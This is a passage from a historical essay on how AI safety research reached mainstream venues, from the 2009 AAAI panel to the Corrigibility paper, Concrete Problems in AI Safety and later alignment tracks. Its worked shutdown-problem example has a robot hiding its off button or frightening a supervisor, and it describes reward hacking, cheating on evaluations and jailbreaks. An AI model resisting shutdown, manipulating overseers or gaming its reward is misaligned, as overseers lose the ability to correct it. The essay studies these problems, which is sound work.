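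Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of Omohundro's conclusion. He asks what an agent with a random utility function would do, and finds some truth in the claim that it would tend to seek power. But the claim is often little help in predicting behaviour, because in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It is more useful when the agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but he doubts the usual arguments that any highly optimised system must do so, which casts doubt on one step of Omohundro's argument.

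The mathematics came long after the Memphis conference, at a 2016 AAAI workshop where Benson-Tilsen and Soares presented *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In it, they call the earlier arguments "purely philosophical". Their model divides the universe into regions and lets an agent use resources from one region to act in another. Extra resources never reduce the agent's options. An agent with no preferences about a region therefore loses nothing by taking resources there, and usually gains something, as long as the effort returns at least the resources it uses, as building solar panels eventually does.

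J. Storrs Hall had argued that powerful machines would behave ethically because they would profit from trade. In the model, however, agents trade only as long as they gain more from it than from taking things by force. This is a fair reply to Hall, but it does not address Thorstad's question of whether designers would build an agent that cares so little about people.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panellists, including Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning. They talked by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

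The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. But the chairs stressed that the biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, after a rapid series of advances, while AI researchers openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, describe the work of three subgroups.

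| Subgroup | What it discussed | Research it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns, control | An intelligence explosion; loss of control over machines | Ways to understand and verify how complex systems can behave; a better definition of "intelligence explosion" |
| Shorter-term challenges | Privacy; criminal uses of AI; passing control between people and machines | Privacy methods; systems that explain their reasoning; computer security |
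| Ethical and legal issues | Liability for a machine's decisions; machines that seem to have feelings | More work with ethicists, psychologists and lawyers |

The panellists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, which would begin when computers designed computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

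The interim report gives little of that explanation. Horvitz and Selman mention the steady and somewhat disappointing progress of AI, which is a reason to expect the problem later but doesn't rule it out. They do not discuss Omohundro's question of whether a very capable system with a badly chosen goal would resist correction. Yet the panel wanted more technical research on an intelligence explosion, including its likelihood and risks.

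On 15 July 2009, Horvitz, Selman and six other panellists presented the panel's conclusions at a large mainstream conference, the *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (IJCAI), in a one-hour afternoon session. But the panel did not issue a call for papers, so researchers who became interested had no particular venue for their work. The interim report reappeared in 2012 in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, which James Moor co-edited.

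In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz describes how the panel led him to propose a century-long programme at Stanford University, with a new report every five years. He lists loss of control among its topics and says that people's anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted". He also expects that delays in using valuable AI will probably do more harm than the dangers some people fear.

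### AGI Impacts at Oxford

The AGI Impacts conference took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012, directly after that year's AGI conference. The academic organisers were Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller, philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their call for papers on PhilEvents, they promised that a selection would appear in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, which had published Allen, Varner and Zinser in 2000. Philosophers could therefore get a journal article out of attending.

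*Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014) reports that the organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. The special issue contains nine papers. As Müller summarises them, five are mainly conceptual, two are about forecasting, and two propose designs for a safe general AI.

- *Conceptual.* Miles Brundage examined the plan to make an AI safe by giving it a machine ethics. He found serious limits to this and traced them to the nature of ethics itself, so better programming would not remove them.
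- *Forecasting.* Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked out a scheme for comparing predictions about AI and applied it to five famous ones. The predictions did poorly, especially the optimistic ones. Omohundro's was among the five, although he had given a keynote at the conference and his paper opens the issue.
- *Formal.* Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov started from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that learns from rewards in an unknown environment. They replaced the rewards with values that the agent learns from more "mature" systems.

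In his own paper, Omohundro repeats the chess example and calls for mathematical proofs that a system is safe. The sceptical AAAI panel had recommended similar research on verification three years earlier. The two groups could therefore agree on some of the work despite disagreeing about the danger, but neither regularly attended the other's venues.

### Why machine learning researchers took little notice

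Attendance is part of the reason. Only one of the 25 AAAI panellists, Peter Stone, had a paper at AGI-08, on transfer learning. Another panellist, Margaret Boden, spoke at the main AGI conference in Oxford. Müller writes that the vast majority of people at that conference also came to AGI Impacts, which was free for them. Machine learning researchers had their own conferences and little professional reason to attend this one too.

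The subject also had an awkward reputation. The wiki *Timeline of AI safety* describes the safety work of 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to extend human abilities through technology. Müller wanted to avoid this association. He notes with approval that only one submission had "singularity" in its title or subtitle, and he thought the word was becoming the trademark of an ideology.

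The AAAI panel had so little effect because its members did not believe that the matter was urgent. Separate attendance can't explain it, since Ng and Mitchell were on the panel. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls a general feeling that the field needed careful study but no immediate action. He writes that the warnings came from outside AI research and seemed too alarmist.

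Before the Oxford conference, Bostrom argued that safety and ethics "cannot be sprinkled on later" (Oxford University, *Conference to examine dangers of artificial intelligence*). Müller wrote that even a 3% chance of human extinction would justify research into the risk, because nobody would stay on a plane with a 3% chance of crashing. He also cited a survey in which experts put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050 above 50%, though he referred readers to Armstrong and colleagues on whether to trust such estimates.

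The plane comparison makes the decision look too easy, because getting off the plane certainly saves the passenger from the crash, while working on AI risk may achieve nothing. Müller worried about this, and asked whether rigorous work was possible when nobody knew what form a general AI would take. He feared that the results might resemble "theological speculation".

The biggest obstacle to experiments was probably the lack of suitable systems to test. A chess program in 2008 had no representation of being switched off, so nobody could test whether it would resist. A researcher who found Omohundro's argument convincing could write another argument or attempt a proof, but neither would have made a strong machine learning paper. Even *Corrigibility* (2015), on how to build a system that accepts correction, offered mathematics rather than experiments. Researchers had no widely read list of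 safety problems they could study in ordinary learning systems until *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016.

By Selman's account, the mood among AI researchers changed about five years after the panel, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. This was largely due to neural networks, which many in the field had given up on. He now found that a good fraction of his colleagues took the prospect of human-level AI seriously, though they did not agree on what to do. Selman suggested provable limits on a system's behaviour, or a separate program to monitor it, and presented these to the AI community as interesting research opportunities.

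## Puerto Rico and Austin, January 2015

Until 2014, mainstream AI researchers and the people who worried about superintelligent machines mostly went to different meetings. In January 2015 they met twice, first at a private conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter and a grant programme, and three weeks later at an AAAI workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas.

### A private conference in San Juan

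The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, was less than a year old when it held the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January. The organisers kept the event secret until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*. They admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives candid discussion as the reason. Under these rules, a well-known researcher could talk about machines taking over without being quoted in the press.

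The scientific committee included all three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. It also included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for the conference.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) names nearly 80 people in the group photograph. Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden had been on the AAAI panel. Bill Hibbard, James Moor and Wendell Wallach had all been involved in the 2005 symposium on machine ethics, and Nick Bostrom had organised the Oxford conference. The biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015) also include economists, a law professor, a moral psychologist and several doctoral students.

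The programme had four themes: economics, law and ethics, how and when people might create human-level AI, and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Selman spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The schedule left more than two hours for the beach on each full afternoon.

Most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to Futurism's *What is AI?*. They had all accepted an invitation to a conference on the subject, so their guesses are weak evidence of what the field as a whole believed.

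### The open letter

Shortly after the conference, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial". By 11 January, the signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives a later total of more than 11,000. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, leading figures in deep learning, signed the letter, as did Steve Omohundro, Ben Goertzel and Vincent Müller.

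The letter is mild. It refers only to "potential pitfalls", without mentioning extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and says that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". Hardly anyone could object to that, so a signature is poor evidence that the person was worried. But many researchers had thought of the subject as science fiction, and it probably helped that the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI had now publicly called such research important and timely.

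### Worries restated as research questions

The letter came with a longer document that gave examples of what to work on. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, divided the problems into short-term and long-term ones. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Bostrom's institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist and a founder of FLI. The short-term problems fall into three groups:

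- *Economics.* Which jobs will machines take over, and in what order? Which markets will AI disrupt? What policies would help people who lose work, and do measures such as GDP capture the benefits and harms?
- *Law and ethics.* Who is liable when a self-driving car crashes? How should the car trade a small risk of injury against certain damage to property? Can autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war? The group also includes privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists.
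- *Computer science.* How can engineers make sure that a system behaves as intended?

The long-term problems concern systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues grouped these problems under the same four headings they used for the short-term problems in computer science.

| Heading | Short-term problem | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: "Did I build the system right?" | Prove that a self-driving car obeys certain constraints | Prove something about a system that rewrites itself repeatedly |
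| Validity: "Did I build the right system?" | Write requirements that rule out unwanted behaviour | Have a system learn human values, and predict how its concepts will carry over to new situations |
| Security | Protect AI systems from attackers | Contain a system that may itself be the attacker |
| Control: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" | Hand control of a vehicle back to a person | Build a system that does not resist shutdown or gather resources it should not have |

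The table shows how a vague fear can become a research problem. One such fear is that a machine will misunderstand what people want. Russell and colleagues start by explaining that a proof can establish that a system's behaviour meets certain requirements if its environment meets certain assumptions. The system can still do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to collect as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt. Its designers should have required a clean floor instead.

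Hibbard's critics had made much the same point with their example of smiling dolls. Programmers will find it easier to accept when the example is a vacuum cleaner, because they know that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code.

The long-term half of the document also departs from machine ethics. Russell and colleagues list machine ethics among the short-term problems, but doubt that anyone could explicitly write down human preferences for a powerful system that acts in many domains. In their view, even encoding the law literally would be far beyond current methods, and it would be unsatisfactory anyway because legislators assume that people will interpret the law flexibly. They suggest inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants by watching what that person does.

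Russell and colleagues argue that the research is worthwhile even if superintelligence is unlikely, as long as its probability is more than negligible. They compare the research to insuring a house against fire, and recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Like Müller's plane, the insurance comparison depends on the assumption that the research will work.

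The document was easy to support because it was so broad. A researcher who thought Omohundro's argument was nonsense could still work on the short-term priorities. But that breadth also meant that much ordinary AI research now counted as work on robust and beneficial AI. Russell and colleagues published the document in AAAI's *AI Magazine* that December. In 2020, the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* still presented many of its own research directions as approaches to these priorities.

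### The grants

In January, Musk pledged 10 million dollars for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI's announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), attributes the pledge to the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", Musk said, and he agreed with them. But he had spoken at the conference, so he was already interested before he saw the signatures.

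FLI received nearly 300 applications and chose 37 projects. It planned to give them about 7 million dollars over up to three years, an average of roughly 190,000 dollars each. Most of this was Musk's money, and Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, added 1,186,000 dollars. FLI held back the remaining 4 million dollars of Musk's pledge for whatever looked most promising later.

The largest grant was about $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). A small grant of $49,310 went to AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) explains that the money helped pay for one part-time researcher.

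The subjects were as varied as those in the priorities document. Three projects were about learning people's preferences by observing them. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, worked on aligning superintelligent systems with human values. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. Other teams studied the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons. Some of the money went to a policy centre run by Oxford and Cambridge.

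Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, received a grant for learning systems that detect when they cannot handle a new situation. He said that AI had begun with problems where everything was known, such as chess, and had moved in the 1980s to uncertainty that designers could express as probabilities. His grant would launch work on "unknown unknowns", which the designers had not anticipated.

Dietterich, Fallenstein, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, Heather Roff and Francesca Rossi, all grant holders, had been in San Juan. Rossi had also helped to organise the conference. The conference may have given them the idea of applying, but FLI may simply have invited the people most likely to do this work anyway.

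### The workshop in Austin

AAAI's workshop on AI and ethics took place on 25 January 2015, one of 16 workshops at that year's AAAI conference, according to *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series* (2015). Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, edited the proceedings. In the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*, a speaker describes the workshop as an attempt to bring together everyone interested in the subject, from people who study how society should use AI to people who want machines to behave ethically. The speaker, who was in the second group, presented work on verifying a robot's ethical behaviour.

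The workshop included a paper by Michael and Susan Anderson on their method of learning ethical principles from cases, and one by Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute, on how an agent acquires its values (both are listed in the dblp bibliography, *AAAI Workshop*). Hibbard, who had been rejected from the Andersons' symposium ten years earlier, contributed a paper on agents that corrupt the source of their own rewards.

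### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

The best-known paper from Austin is about switching a machine off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, begin with the observation that anyone who finds a bug in an ordinary program can stop the program and change it. A much more capable system might prevent this, for the reasons Omohundro gave. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it does at least the following:

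- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
- does not manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents

Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no reason to deceive people or block the off switch. They reject the obvious idea of penalising such behaviour, because the agent would still have an incentive to mislead its programmers and would look for a way that the penalty did not cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

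They study a small version of this, the shutdown problem. The programmers have a utility function for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and a button for turning the agent off. They need a combined utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey the button.
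5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In the model, the agent acts once, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. If *N* is the utility function for normal work and *S* is one that rewards shutting down, the simplest combination is

utility = *N* if nobody presses the button, and *S* if somebody does

Suppose a robot gets one unit of utility for each parcel it sorts and expects to sort 100 today. There is a 40% chance a supervisor will press the shutdown button before it starts. The robot could hide the button, which lowers the chance to 10%, or frighten the supervisor, which raises it to 90%. Either would take the time needed to sort 10 parcels. If someone presses the button, the robot gets a fixed reward for shutting down and nothing for carrying on.

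With a reward of 20, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, and hiding it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83. The robot therefore hides the button. The table gives the results for this and two other rewards.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide the button | Frighten the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68 | **83** | 27 |
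| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |
| 300 | 180 | 111 | **279** |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the robot resists shutdown, and if it is too high, the robot tries to cause it. A robot that cannot reach its own shutdown button might do something harmful to make people press it.

A reward of 100 works here because it equals what the robot expects from a day's work. But if a new conveyor belt lets the robot sort 500 parcels, leaving the button alone is worth 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 100 = 340 and hiding it is worth 0.9 × 490 + 0.1 × 100 = 451, so the robot hides it again.

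### The correcting term, and what still fails

Armstrong had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent gets *S* plus a correcting term if somebody presses the button:

correcting term = (expected *N* if nobody presses) − (expected *S* if somebody presses)

This number depends on the agent's first action, so the programmers do not fix it in advance. For the robot with the new conveyor belt and a reward of 20, the term is 500 − 20 = 480 if it leaves the button alone. A press is then worth 20 + 480 = 500, the same as a day's work. If the robot hides the button, it can expect only 490 whether or not anyone presses, so it leaves the button alone. It also shuts down when someone presses, because that gives it 500 and carrying on would give it only 480.

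This meets the first condition, and the robot will no longer give up even one parcel to change the chance of a press. But it also will not give up one to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing the software for a fleet of forklifts, and adding a stop command takes as long as sorting one parcel. With the command, it expects to sort 500 parcels. Without it, the forklifts would keep moving after a press and might injure someone, so the programmers have set *S* at −1,000 for that case.

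The robot leaves the command out. It expects to sort 501 parcels if nobody presses, so the correcting term is 501 + 1,000 = 1,501, and a press is worth −1,000 + 1,501 = 501. The term offsets the harm. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in normal work and however bad the result for *S*, so the fourth condition fails completely.

"Corrigibility" illustrates another failure with a coin toss. An agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of *N* without a press is 10. The correcting term makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent expects 10 either way. It therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely. Similarly,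 an agent without access to its button might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointment so that people would switch it off.

Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve the coin problem. They think the forklift problem is harder, because compensation is the central idea of the technique. They also point out that nobody has properly defined shutdown. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that has half finished a building should stop every crane at once, even with people underneath.

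Soares and colleagues conclude that corrigibility is a "wide-open" problem. That is an unusual result for a paper that people still cite, and a workshop was a sensible place for it. The mathematics isn't deep. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains that the results follow directly from the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. Soares and colleagues expected later researchers to use a quite different framework. Their addition to Omohundro's argument was a list of conditions that anyone could use to check a proposed solution.

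Philosophers have since taken up the problem. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off and do no further harm. In the parcel example, this is the row with a reward of 300, where the robot frightens the supervisor. Such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this danger is not so serious, partly because a system that can reach its own button doesn't need to manipulate anyone.

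### Phoenix, 2016

AAAI held a second workshop, now called AI, Ethics and Society, in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016. The tentative schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists seven talks and six posters for the morning, on subjects from moral rules for robots to teaching computer science students ethics with a short story. Jessica Taylor proposed a safer alternative to agents that maximise utility. David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman presented reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions, something Hibbard had found missing in 2005.

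According to Conn's *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* (2016), researchers with FLI grants gave the afternoon talks, all on technical subjects. Fuxin Li, for example, spoke about image recognition systems that make large errors when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to see. Benjamin Rubinstein showed how small changes to one face can make a system mistake it for someone else's.

The most disputed talk was Walsh's "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen", where "singularity" means an intelligence explosion. In one of the two arguments Conn reports, Walsh argued that human knowledge has grown enormously while people's ability to learn has hardly changed. A new language, for example, is as hard to learn as it ever was. If people can't teach themselves to learn faster, Walsh saw no reason to think that machines would be able to.

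His other argument is that even steady improvement need not lead to an explosion. If a machine with an intelligence of 100 designs a successor with 120, but each later gain is half the one before, the next machines reach 130, 135 and 137.5, and none ever reaches 140. If each generation were instead 20% more intelligent than the last, the tenth successor would be at about 619. Walsh considered limited growth just as possible as explosive growth.

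Several people in the audience objected loudly. Tegmark got a laugh by pointing out that the two views were consistent, since Walsh was arguing that a singularity might not happen and the audience was arguing that it might. He said that as long as nobody knows, it is wise to do the research and plan ahead.

Walsh's comparison with people seems weak, because Omohundro's argument is about machines that can rewrite their own software, and people can't rewrite their own brains. His argument from shrinking gains is better. It shows that self-improvement doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, though some who warn of one assume it does. But it doesn't show where the limit would be, and Walsh expected superintelligent machines. The parcel robot hides its button without improving itself, so the case for work on corrigibility holds even if Walsh is right.

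The series' third meeting was in San Francisco in February 2017, and Walsh again edited the proceedings. In 2018, AAAI and the ACM started a full conference on the subject, AIES.

### The venues, the money, the book and the machines

The work on corrigibility predates the Austin workshop. MIRI announced the paper in *New paper* (2014) on 18 October 2014, three months before the workshop, and Armstrong had proposed utility indifference years earlier. Russell and colleagues cited the paper in their version of 23 January, two days before it was presented in Austin. The workshop gave the paper a place in AAAI's proceedings and an audience outside MIRI's circle. The Andersons had also been working on their method for about ten years before the workshop.

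Many of the long-term questions also came from existing literature, especially Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Russell and colleagues cite it six times in their section on long-term problems, on subjects such as containing a dangerous system and preventing it from tampering with its rewards, but not at all in their section on short-term problems. The book's publication can't be the only reason so many AI researchers were willing to listen, because Omohundro had published its central argument in 2008 and most of them had ignored it.

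Progress in deep learning explains this better, as Selman thought, and the open letter begins with successes in speech recognition and image classification. Without those successes, DeepMind's founders and the president of AAAI probably would not have spent that weekend discussing the intelligence explosion.

The conference put these researchers in the same room as people with money. FLI says the letter led to Musk's pledge. It has an interest in saying so, but the order of events fits. The money then visibly affected a venue, since the grant holders took up the whole afternoon in Phoenix. Its effect on what they worked on is harder to judge. Dietterich described his project as a new kind of research, but grant winners generally describe their projects that way. Because the priorities were broad, others may have found it easy to describe work they already had in mind as safety research.

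The grants would also last at most three years. A doctoral student who wanted to continue after that would need publications that a computer science department valued, and departments did not value workshop papers on unsolved problems.

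## Safety research at the machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers build their careers by publishing at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018). Safety researchers began running workshops at these conferences in 2016. By 2025 they also had their own track in the main programme of AAAI's conference, which covers all of AI.

### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

In April 2016 Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford posted a call for papers for a one-day workshop at ICML in New York. One of his five co-organisers was Tom Dietterich, who had a Future of Life Institute (FLI) grant for work on systems that notice when they are out of their depth. Two others, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI. The workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, asked how anyone can be confident that a system that has worked well will go on doing so when its inputs are new, or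 come from an attacker. The organisers divided this into three subjects:

- *Robustness.* How can a system recognise a bad input and act cautiously when failure is expensive?
- *Adaptation.* How can it detect a large change in its surroundings, and what should it do if it is also unsure of its objective?
- *Monitoring.* How can people judge whether a large system still works, and step in if it doesn't?

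The call's examples were self-driving cars and surgical assistants. It does not mention superintelligence or even "AI safety", though it describes the systems it hopes for as "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoes FLI's open letter. Researchers who worked on faulty sensors could submit a paper without having a view on whether AI might cause human extinction.

MIRI was trying to attract the same people that summer. It scheduled its *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, three weeks of talks and workshops at its Berkeley offices, to end the day before ICML.

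The second workshop was held at NIPS in Barcelona that December. Steinhardt, Percy Liang and Adrian Weller stayed on as organisers, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto joined them. In their abstract for NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, they add "awareness", a system's ability to tell that something has changed, and ask how to deploy systems on a scale where people can no longer monitor them. Anca Dragan gave an invited talk called *Learning Reliable Objectives* (2016), so the programme also covered how a machine learns what people want. The 2017 workshop, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, also invited game theorists and cognitive scientists.

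CSER, the Cambridge centre for existential risk, co-sponsored the Barcelona meeting. It counted 29 papers and described them as work in AI safety, a label the organisers had avoided. CSER said it funded the meeting because such workshops embed safety in the wider field, encourage leading researchers to publish on it, and give them a place to do so, though the last reason somewhat overstates what a workshop offers.

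It is hard to say how much of this research was new. Researchers had already written a great deal about robustness and how a system can explore safely, and some of the 29 papers would surely have existed without the workshop.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Steinhardt also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which appeared as a preprint that June, the month of the New York workshop. The other five authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by a poorly chosen objective, a careless learning process or some other mistake in building the system. It describes five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

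| Problem | Source of the failure | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores most of the environment | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way through |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Switch off its own vision, because it earns its reward when it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it can't ask about every item |
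| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The environment differs from the one in training | Use its office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Most of these worries were older than the paper. Russell and colleagues had already described a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dirt to collect it again, which is a case of reward hacking. The paper added detail about what a researcher could try.

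The problem of side effects shows how this worked. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point per minute. The direct route takes 2 minutes and scores 8, but breaks a vase. Going round the vase takes 5 minutes and scores 5, so the robot takes the direct route. The designers could subtract points for a broken vase, but the room also contains walls, sockets and laptops, and nobody can list everything. They might instead subtract 4 points for every object, other than the box, that has changed since the start. The direct route then scores 4, so the robot goes round.

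Amodei and colleagues explain that this penalty doesn't work because it applies no matter who made the change. When an employee takes her coat and goes home, the robot loses 4 points, so it would gain by spending up to 3 minutes locking her in. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. She would have left in that case too, so the robot loses no points for the missing coat. But standing still can be harmful, for example when a robot is holding something heavy. The result also depends on how the designers describe the room, since they can describe a spinning fan as either staying the same or constantly changing.

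Another option is to penalise the robot for having influence, whether or not it uses it. It would then avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure of influence is empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's choices can carry into its surroundings. If an agent can reliably bring about *n* different outcomes, then

empowerment = log₂ *n* bits

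A robot that can arrange some paperclips in 16 ways has an empowerment of 4 bits. A robot with a button that cuts the power to a million homes has only 1 bit, because it can either press the button or leave it alone. A penalty on empowerment would therefore be larger for the first robot, even though the second could do far more harm. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that the idea fails as it stands and offer it as a starting point for further work.

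"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suited machine learning researchers, who typically publish a method together with results on a task. They could test a method in a simulated room with a vase, whereas a philosopher's argument about superintelligence gave them no task. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each of the five problems, which they had chosen because they were "ready for experimentation today". They also framed the problems in terms of familiar techniques and reviewed the existing work on exploration and distributional shift, so specialists in those subjects found that they were already doing safety research.

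"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explicitly set aside superintelligent agents with the wrong goal, which had been the focus of public discussion. It argued that such extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation.

The drawback of this framing was that a reader could accept all five problems and still see no danger to humanity. Amodei and colleagues remark only briefly that the shutdown problem is interesting in its own right. They expected the five problems to become more important as systems became more capable, and asked whether existing methods would scale. But a method that stops a simple robot from breaking vases may not restrain a system that understands the penalty and looks for ways around it. Soares and colleagues had raised this doubt about penalties in general a year earlier, and the cleaning robot examples do not resolve it.

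"Concrete Problems" never appeared at a conference. Its influence is some evidence that a preprint by well-placed people can set a research agenda without a venue, although the workshops gave researchers who worked on its problems somewhere to submit their results.

### What became of the five problems

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned four of the five problems, all except scalable oversight, into small computer games in which an agent moves around a board of squares. It added safe interruptibility, the requirement that people can override an agent at any time, which is close to the shutdown problem. The agent sees one score, and a second, hidden score measures what the designers actually want. Two standard learning algorithms did well on the visible score. They failed in the games where that score left out something important, which was unsurprising because they had no mechanism for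 dealing with the omission. The finding was minor, but it gave other researchers a baseline to improve on, and the paper suggests that a later version could become a standard test.

The 172 papers in AAAI's special track on alignment are a convenient sample for checking whether researchers still work on the problems. The contents pages list 66 for AAAI (2025) and 106 for AAAI (2026). Two of the titles contain "scalable oversight", one contains "side effects", and none mentions reward hacking, safe exploration or distributional shift. Titles are a crude guide, though, and most of the problems still appear in some form.

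Scalable oversight has done best and is a named topic in the track's calls for papers. The problem is now an everyday one because people ask language models for long arguments that they cannot easily check. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues wrote both of the 2026 papers on it. One presents a collection of flawed reasoning with the errors marked, for oversight research, and the other is about confirmation bias.

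Research on side effects has moved from examples set in offices to text. The paper with "side effects" in its title is about steering language models, where a request to change one thing about a text can change others. Research on reward hacking continues under other names, in papers such as "Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends" and one on how much language models cheat on evaluations.

The focus has largely moved from distributional shift to deliberate attacks. Seven of the titles mention jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025) lists ten sessions for the 2026 conference, four of which have robustness, security or attacks in their names. The question in 2016 also included attackers, but the cleaning robot example was about an unfamiliar factory floor rather than a person trying to trick the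 robot.

Safe exploration has nearly disappeared as a topic. The closest title is about several agents that learn under safety rules written in ordinary language. The topic probably faded because language models learn mostly from existing text, so they don't risk causing accidents by trying out actions as a robot would. It may come back now that developers train agents to operate phones and computers. One paper from 2026 already offers a test of how safely such agents control a mobile phone.

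Some current problems were not on the 2016 list. AAAI's call for its 2027 track includes flattery by chatbots, people's emotional reliance on them, and what happens to a measurement "when systems recognize that they are being tested". The last is a particular problem for this research because it relies on tests.

### More workshops, and one by invitation

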